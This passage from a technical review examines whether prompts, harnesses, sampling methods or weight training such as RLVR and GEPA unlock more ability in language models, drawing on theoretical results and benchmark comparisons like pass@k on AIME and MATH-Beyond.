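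The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably partly because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs on the 45 hardest bugs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

Some comparisons still show wide gaps between harnesses. *EverydayBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking things up and making plans. The model passed 32.5% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and between 13.0% and 22.1% in three others. The best and worst harnesses differ by 15 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. On TerminalBench-2, published scores for Opus 4.6 range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode, although Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the top score from ForgeCode's public code. Several teams tune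 their harnesses on the benchmark's 89 tasks, so part of that range probably reflects fit to those tasks.

A harness's score can depend more on how well it is connected to the benchmark than on its design. Liu and Han cite one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They recommend publishing a rerun of the same harness beside every comparison. By their estimate, a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and even 445 tasks can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about 5 points.

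## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do to fixed weights

Every experiment so far reports the best prompt or harness that one search found, and a longer search might have found a better one. A proof can cover all possible prompts, but most available proofs concern small or specially built networks, and applying them to a commercial model takes further argument.

### Networks built to take instructions

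Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that with the right prompt, a single fixed transformer can compute anything a computer program can. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models.) The prompt is a program in a tiny language whose instructions move along one of two tapes of zeros and ones, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The weights act as the processor. At each step, the network uses the program and its own earlier output to work out the state of the tapes, then writes down what happens next.

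The network has finitely many weights, so it can't have memorized infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt can't list the answers for inputs of any length. The model has to write out its steps, since without a chain of thought a transformer can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues designed the weights themselves, and the theorem doesn't imply that training on text would produce such weights.

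A second group of results concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let each position in a text draw on others. A head scores every position available to it, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and averages the vectors at those positions, weighted by share. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that one head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right vectors before the input. Each added vector marks a location and carries a value, and the output depends mostly on the values of the vectors nearest the input.

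Despite the title, these weights were also constructed rather than trained. In the smallest case the proof covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of vectors it allows for by more than 10^113, though far fewer may be enough in practice. The number required also depends on the network's design. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly lowers a similar bound by changing one function in the first layer of a constructed eight-layer network.

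In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that suitable input vectors can make a one-layer network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class. The vectors encode sample points of the function, and attention averages the samples closest to the question. Because a random network has learned nothing, everything specific to the function comes from the prompt, and writing that prompt requires knowing the function's values. This kind of universality is therefore not evidence of ability in the weights, just as a high score is not evidence about a model when the harness contains the answer key.

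### What a prefix does inside one layer

The same three researchers had earlier found a limit that holds for any weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked at what happens inside one attention layer when a prefix comes before the text. Suppose a head gives three words of a question 50%, 30% and 20% of its attention. A prefix competes for that attention, and if it takes 40%, the words are left with 30%, 18% and 12%. The first word still gets two and a half times as much as the third. For a prefix of one vector that takes a share a,

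new share of each word = (1 − a) × old share

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × v

where v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. So the prefix can push the layer's output toward v, but it can't make the head prefer the third word to the first. Training can, because it changes how the head computes the scores.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on toy models. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while the best prefix found by training scored 0%. Another small model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. When not told which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%.

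A prefix could also combine learned skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% on a task the model had never seen, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, LoRA scored 92% on that counting task and a prefix with exactly as many trained parameters scored 0%, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

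The rule about relative attention covers only one layer at a time. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes, a prefix changes what lower layers pass upward, which can change the attention in higher layers. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is still more limited than the effect of training. But *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of real language models considerably and still performed badly, so fixed attention can't fully explain their poor performance. The paper instead suggests a trade-off in which a long prefix crowds out the input and a short one has little influence.

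The rule also assumes the rest of the text is fixed. A prompt that gets a model to write out intermediate steps adds new text for every layer to attend to, which is how the network built by Qiu and colleagues can carry out any program. The toy models had no room to write such steps.

### Soft prompts

Each token in a text prompt enters the network as one of a fixed list of vectors. A soft prompt instead uses vectors that training can set to any values, while the weights stay frozen. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) trains extra vectors at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent set of vectors for every layer, but the reverse isn't true.

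A soft prompt can produce more outputs than a text prompt of the same length. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, without trying to find them all. In principle, the difference can be much larger. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, and a one-token text prompt can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues constructed a network in which one soft vector can select any of the 27, because the vector's coordinates contain the answer to every question.

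With ordinary weights, soft prompts can still fail where training would succeed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that share a token and shows that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights reproduce it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained a network to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, then tried to adapt it to coins with only two possible biases.

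Suppose the two kinds of coin come up heads 20% and 80% of the time. The ideal predictor starts undecided between them and quickly settles on one. No record of past flips can make the original predictor undecided between 20% and 80%, because each record only makes it favor biases around a single value. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal, and changing the weights gave more flexibility. Users who can only send text to a model also can't use soft prompts.

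### Counting what fits in a prompt

A simpler limit applies to any network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 16,600 bits. Suppose the model has to answer a list of yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as whether each of a series of past coin flips came up heads. For n questions there are 2^n possible lists of answers, and at temperature 0 each prompt produces only one. With 20,000 questions, prompts of this length can produce at most about one in 2^3,400 of the possible lists. Even if only 90% of the answers have to be right, no set of weights lets such prompts match every possible list of answers to more than about 31,300 questions.

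Weights can hold far more information. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 128 billion bits, as much as nearly eight million of these prompts. Even the pair of thin LoRA matrices described earlier, with about 65,000 numbers, holds about a million bits. These figures are the most the weights could store, and training may use only a small part of that capacity.

The count limits how many unrelated facts a prompt can teach, because the prompt has to contain every fact that the weights don't. It barely limits which skill a prompt can select, because choosing one of a million skills takes 20 bits, which fit in two tokens. When Reynolds and McDonell got good translations from GPT-3 with two language names and some colons, the prompt only had to identify the task, since the French and English were already in the weights.

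A short prompt can also determine the answers to infinitely many questions if they follow a rule, such as "Say yes if the number is prime", provided the model can carry out the test. Prompts can be much longer than 1,000 tokens. A million tokens can hold several reference books, although the model still has to find the right passage and use it.

### Why the best text prompt is hard to find

Even when a good prompt exists, finding it may take too long. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, ask whether any text prompt within a length limit makes a given transformer likely enough to produce the required answers to a set of questions. The limit is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the answers' length. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed prompt is quick to check, but no known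 method finds one quickly in every case.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a prompt. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Yu and colleagues build a vocabulary with one token for each variable and one for each condition. Their network measures how much of the text each variable's token takes up, and treats a large share as true and a tiny share as false. The required answer lists the conditions in order, and the network makes each one likely only if the prompt's choices satisfy it. A prompt that makes the whole answer likely therefore solves the puzzle, so a fast way to find such prompts, together with a simple check for solutions in which all the variables have the same value, would solve every such puzzle quickly.

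This result covers the worst case, with a network and vocabulary built from the puzzle, so it doesn't show that prompts are hard to find for a model trained on ordinary text. It also concerns the best possible prompt, and Yu and colleagues say it doesn't extend to methods that settle for a local optimum, as practical prompt optimizers do. Still, it parallels Branwen's rule about sampling, because a tester can quickly check a prompt that works, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no working prompt exists.

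### Prompts that cannot do every task

Yu and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of questions, no transformer can give every possible pair of answers using text prompts of polynomial length. The proof uses two different questions of equal length, whose required answers share a long opening and differ only in the last token. There are only finitely many short prompts, so there is some shared opening that none of them can produce. With a long prompt, when the network predicts the last token, the two inputs differ only in the few words of the question, which sit between a very long prompt and a very long answer. The network's two predictions are then almost identical, so it can't make both of the required endings more than 55% likely.

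The argument holds only if answers can be of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues show that if answers have a maximum length, someone who knows the questions in advance can design a transformer that prompts can steer to any set of answers.

The same dilution affects prompts that are very short or very long compared with the answer. If prompt length grows more slowly than answer length, the prompt's effect on the average token becomes negligible as the answer gets longer. If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the network responds in nearly the same way to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. For some constructed networks, making the prompt's length proportional to the answer's avoids both problems, and Yu and colleagues recommend doing this in practice.

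That advice goes further than the theorems support. A small average effect per token can add up over a whole answer. If a prompt raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. The theorem also concerns the probability of one specified text, whereas a short instruction may lead the model to a different correct answer.

The proof for long prompts relies on a limit to how strongly attention can favor one word over the others, and that limit may be very high. A head that scores one word 20 points above the rest gives it as much weight as 485 million other words, far more than any prompt contains. The theorems don't give the length at which either problem would appear in a real model.

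### How many examples a prompt needs

Yu and colleagues also bound how far a prompt's results on the examples used to find it can differ from its results on new ones. Let N be the number of examples, T the vocabulary size and L the maximum prompt length in tokens. Count a question as solved if the model gives the required answer at least some set probability. Then, with probability 1 − δ, every prompt of up to L tokens has a solved share on the examples that differs from its share on all questions of that kind by at most

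[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))] / √N

For prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 37 million examples to guarantee a difference of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including any that fit the examples by luck. Apart from constants, the main part of the formula matches the earlier rule for the luck in picking the best of k prompts, with k equal to the number of possible prompts.

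A real search tests far fewer prompts. For 50 prompts written without access to the scoring questions, a standard bound gives the same guarantee with about 1,500 questions. An optimizer that repeatedly rewrites its prompts based on scores on the same questions needs more, because information about those questions leaks into the prompts.

Unless the search is restricted, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to prompt length. Yu and colleagues prove this by constructing a network that has a different prompt for every possible set of N examples. With each prompt, the network answers that prompt's set correctly and fails on everything else. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of about 430 tokens can fit 1,000 examples perfectly and still fail on at least 95% of all questions.

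## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers that sampling cannot

RLVR can only reward attempts that a model has already sampled, so it may produce no answers that a user couldn't get by sampling the original model many times. If it only makes rare successes more common, someone who has a reliable verifier and can draw many samples would gain little from the training beyond needing fewer samples.

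### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared three Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and one Llama model with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without solved examples.

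The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A model trained with a stronger recipe began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model and still lost the lead. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

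When Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results, and each trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Lost variety explains only part of the fall in coverage. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's increased coverage slightly, but it remained below the base model's.

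On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR models remain bounded by their base models.

### Do the base models only guess?

A base model's answers vary more, so lucky guesses on numerical questions probably help it more than they help its trained version. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, especially for AIME, but the programming results, where guessing hardly matters, also suggest that luck does not explain the base model's success.

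Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A language model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by an RLVR method called DAPO. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024.

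This result depends on how the judge treats missing steps. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a base model may leave out steps that it worked through correctly. A judge that marks such answers wrong would favor the trained model, which has learned to write out more of its steps.

Wen and colleagues also give a reason why rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose a share c of attempts at a problem have sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average scores are

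sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning (c), and that sound attempts reach the correct answer 90% of the time (α) and flawed ones 10% (β). After rewards are normalized within each group, sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. But a group in which every attempt fails gives no training signal. This explains why a model becomes more reliable on problems it sometimes solves, but doesn't settle whether it can learn to solve the others.

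### Longer training

Most of these models were trained fairly briefly. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and reported that it solved problems its starting model missed even with extensive sampling. The training method penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy, but periodically replaces that copy with the current model so that the model can keep changing.

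*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which four of ProRL's researchers co-wrote, compared two ProRL models with their starting model question by question. It used 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question on most benchmarks. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793.

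The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a graph-coloring task, the success rate with one attempt was 12% before training and 96% after, but both models solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts. On three other tasks, including graph coloring with 20 vertices, a ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

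Even if Wu and colleagues ran the same model twice, some questions would be solved in only one of the runs, because the model rarely answers them correctly. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and they found 48 gains and 175 losses. The losses in mathematics are harder to interpret. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems, but 8,192 blind guesses per problem would solve nearly all 30. Wu and colleagues also found that RLVR can make final answers less varied even while the wording becomes more varied. The starting model may therefore have solved some of the lost problems only by guessing.

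*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides are right, but about different stages of training. Early training concentrates on solutions that already work and can narrow coverage, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. The checkpoints that Wu and colleagues tested don't fit this pattern neatly, because coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training and ended below where it had started.

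### Within reach at what budget?

A language model normally gives every possible token a positive probability, so it can produce any finite text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. In this sense a base model can already reach every solution, and RLVR couldn't add one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would also succeed eventually. With tokens chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular 200-token solution would come up about once in 10^1,000 attempts.

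The claim that sampling cannot reach an answer is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A test with 1,024 attempts has a 0.1% chance of finding a solution, while one with three million has a 95% chance. If RLVR raises the success rate to 10%, it has added a new ability by the standard of the smaller test, but by the standard of the larger it has reduced the number of attempts the model needs to solve a problem it could already solve.

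If 1,024 attempts all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Sampling settings also affect which answers a model can produce. Yue and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, which at each step kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Some texts therefore had zero probability because of a setting that anyone could change without changing the weights.

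In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of high-school competition problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They first checked that a stronger model could reproduce each listed answer. Each trained model is tested on the problems that its own starting model missed, and its expansion rate is the share it solves, again with 1,024 attempts.

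| Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model missed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | RLVR | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Distillation here means fine-tuning on long solutions written by a stronger model. It seems to expand what a model can reach far more than RLVR does, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven. The four RLVR models had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, before RLVR began, whereas the two distilled Qwen3 models started as plain base models and had more room to improve.

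The low expansion rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The starting models missed these problems in one run of 1,024 attempts, and a second run without any training would probably solve a few of them. Chance could therefore explain part of a 5% expansion rate, though it is unlikely to explain 59% or 66%.

Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled 7-billion-weight model scored well above its base model at every k they tested. This makes sense because a teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never sample. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same base model on the same problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RLVR. On Minerva, RLVR led 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but supervised fine-tuning led 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts.

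Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights answered incorrectly at temperature 0 before RLVR but correctly afterwards. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once.

The original model solved those problems 23.5% of the time on average with a single sample, and it solved 91% of them within 16 samples. The result therefore explains many of the improvements on an easy benchmark, but it is little evidence about problems that a model solves once in a million attempts. In another experiment with a small model, Du and colleagues found that short training mostly taught it to put answers in the required format. A further 2,000 training steps then raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the format didn't count.

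### Sampling from a sharper distribution

If RLVR mainly makes likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same with frozen weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which aims to draw each complete text with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the text's probability under the base model. They used α = 4, so a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

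Low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose a model's first token can be A or B. After A there is only one possible continuation, and the full text has a probability of 40%. After B there are three possible continuations, and each full text has a probability of 20%.

| Text | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
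| The text that starts with A | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Each of the three that start with B | 20% | 28% | 5% |

At low temperature, the model usually starts with B, because B is the more likely first token. The single most likely text, which starts with A, therefore appears less often than in ordinary sampling. Power sampling uses the probabilities of whole texts, so it favors A. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where a likely first step can lead to several weak continuations and a less likely one to a single strong solution.

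Nobody can compute p^α for every possible text and pick from the list, so the method approaches the target by repeated rewriting:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far, and have the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep either the new version or the old one, according to the rule below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then write the next block.

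The rule accepts the new version with probability

min{ 1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new) }

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other. If the model rewrites at temperature 1, the q terms cancel one power of p. With α = 4, a new version that is half as likely as the old one then replaces it one time in eight. Accepting some less likely versions keeps the method from getting stuck. With enough repetitions the texts would follow the target distribution exactly, and ten are an approximation. The method needs no verifier, because it judges each version only by the model's own probabilities.

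Karan and Du compared it with GRPO on three models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

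Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, although the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics. On MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than the GRPO model whenever both had several attempts. But low temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on that test, without extra computation. Power sampling added the other 5.8 and generated nearly nine times as many tokens. Its largest win over GRPO was almost 60 points, on HumanEval with a small Phi model, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

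### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems and then looked for the source of the gain from RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. The main test used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per answer. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

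Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.58%, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling and 16.67% for sampling at temperature 0. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% at temperature 0. With the 8-billion-weight version of the model, it scored lower than both other methods in each year. A variant that rewrote only from selected positions scored 9.84% over all 120 problems.

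On MATH-500, an easier test, power sampling raised three models' scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points, roughly a fifth to a quarter of RLVR's gain. This is far less than the 25 points Karan and Du reported, partly because the ordinary sampling in this comparison already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6. The method also seems to work less well on long answers. On AIME, it raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and repetitive text can be very probable without being correct. A better sampler or a larger output limit might produce larger gains.

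Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side, comparing their most likely next tokens for the same text at each step. The base model sampled the next token as usual unless these tokens differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's most likely token. Insertions made up about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RLVR.

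| Procedure | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two models disagree | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and all 1,920 of the mixed responses began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, while forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%. The base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 35% figure is approximate. Still, part of what RLVR did here was choose an opening, which a search over opening words could in principle find without training.

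The later insertions added another 5.2 points. Most changed ordinary words, and only about 3% were openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait", though some of those mattered when they came at the right moment. In one successful response, a "Wait" inserted after the solution reached a total of 809 led to a check for double-counting.

The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that forced "Wait" at points where the two models often disagreed. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. A rule that also forced the beginning of words like "Recheck" lowered it to 2.29%. The base model evidently needs to pause at particular places that simple rules can't identify.

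Token borrowing can locate the gain, but it doesn't count as elicitation from a frozen model because it has to run an already trained model at every step. In the earlier notation, the changed weights are part of the procedure h.

The borrowed information may also be substantial. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, so 4% is about 250 insertions. If each insertion only decided between two equally likely options, together they would supply 250 bits, while picking the best of 10,000 samples takes about 13 bits. Many of the insertions were paraphrases that probably made no difference, so the useful amount is likely much smaller. But "4% of tokens" may still understate the contribution, because an early insertion affects everything the base model writes afterwards.

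The experiment does show that the base model can carry out most of a solution once something else makes the key choices. It also complicates the argument from pass@k. Zhang and colleagues drew hundreds of samples per problem from each model and from the mixture.

| Qwen3-4B on AIME | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
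| Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

As Yue and colleagues would predict, the trained model's lead had disappeared by k = 256. The mixture scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was almost as large but less certain. Drawing 92% of whole responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the two models within a response. RLVR had taught the model useful choices, and at least some of the accompanying loss of variety could be undone without losing them.

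### Watching new strategies form

Nobody can list everything in an ordinary language model's training text, so a strategy that seems new may be a rare one from that text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Its texts consisted of single steps that replace one string of letters with another according to fixed rules. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens.

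On the harder problems, the ordinary steps didn't fit within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also be rewarded for an answer it reached through an invalid step. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check whether each step was valid.

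The table gives the starting model's pass@1,024 on 16 problems at each difficulty level. Level 1 problems fit within the limit, and each later level needs one more ordinary step than the one before.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, even though training had included only levels 1 to 3. It first got better at ordinary steps. Shortcuts then became more common, and the model increasingly reused ones it had found earlier.

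Training can get past a limit on sampling by learning the parts of a solution separately, while independent sampling has to get them all right in one attempt. Suppose a problem needs five shortcuts and the starting model has a 1% chance of taking each one. Sampling the whole solution takes about ten billion attempts. But easier problems may need only one of the shortcuts, and a hundred attempts at such a problem will usually include a success to reward. If training raises each probability to 80%, the model will solve the full problem in about 33% of attempts.

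Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled, and it took many invalid shortcuts. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy every step in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules. GRPO also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures. The original training text mattered too, because shortcuts emerged reliably only if it contained runs of consecutive reductions. Text with about as many reductions scattered among other steps was not enough.

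The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO on the final answer. At four difficulty levels where single-gate steps no longer fit within the token limit, the model rarely solved any circuits in 1,024 attempts before GRPO. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits.

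This is good evidence that RLVR can build a procedure that sampling would almost never produce in full. But the token limit was a major reason the old weights failed. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so with a higher limit it could probably have solved many of the others one gate at a time.

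## Search and weight changes compared on the same tasks

Pass@k shows what sampling can get from the original weights, but people choosing between search and training usually want to know what score each reaches on their own task and what resources each requires. In 2023, Microsoft's Medprompt combined retrieved examples, written reasoning and voting to raise GPT-4's score to about 90% on a set of medical exam questions, ahead of Med-PaLM 2, a model Google had fine-tuned on medicine. Because the two methods were applied to different models, this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by running search and training on the same starting weights.

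### Longer training reverses GEPA's result

GEPA beat GRPO in a comparison that stopped training after 24,000 rollouts. For *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a team that includes GEPA's first author trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, for much longer. In one of their tasks, CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function will return. In another, HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles still needed to check a claim.

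| Procedure | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA's prompt, original weights | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

On both tasks, prompt search produced less than half the gain from training. In GEPA's own experiments, its prompts had beaten GRPO by 13.7 points on HoVer. The training budget is a likely reason for the reversal. Each training step here used 256 rollouts, so the CodeIO comparison, made at step 1,100, came after about 280,000 of them. At that rate, the earlier study's 24,000 rollouts would have lasted fewer than 100 steps. The two studies also used different versions of HoVer and different training algorithms, so the budget may not fully explain the reversal. Prompt search gained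 less than training here even though a stronger model wrote the prompts, GPT-5.2 instead of Qwen3-8B itself.

This is good evidence against the claim that search sets the practical limit, at least for search over prompts. A wider search space would change the comparison. For example, a harness that ran the Python function would answer nearly every CodeIO question, but its score would no longer measure what the model can do.

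Starting training from GEPA's prompt made almost no difference to the final score. On HoVer-hard, giving the initial prompt search as many rollouts as the alternating method uses on prompts didn't help either. Training apparently teaches the model most of what is in the prompt.

The alternating method, Fast-Slow Training, uses GEPA to update a set of prompts for the current weights before each block of six training steps. On these two tasks the set has eight prompts, and each of the eight attempts at a problem uses a different one. Training then compares all eight attempts, so it can reward a success that only one prompt produced. Counting those used by GEPA, the method needed about half as many rollouts as ordinary reinforcement learning to match the latter's best score.

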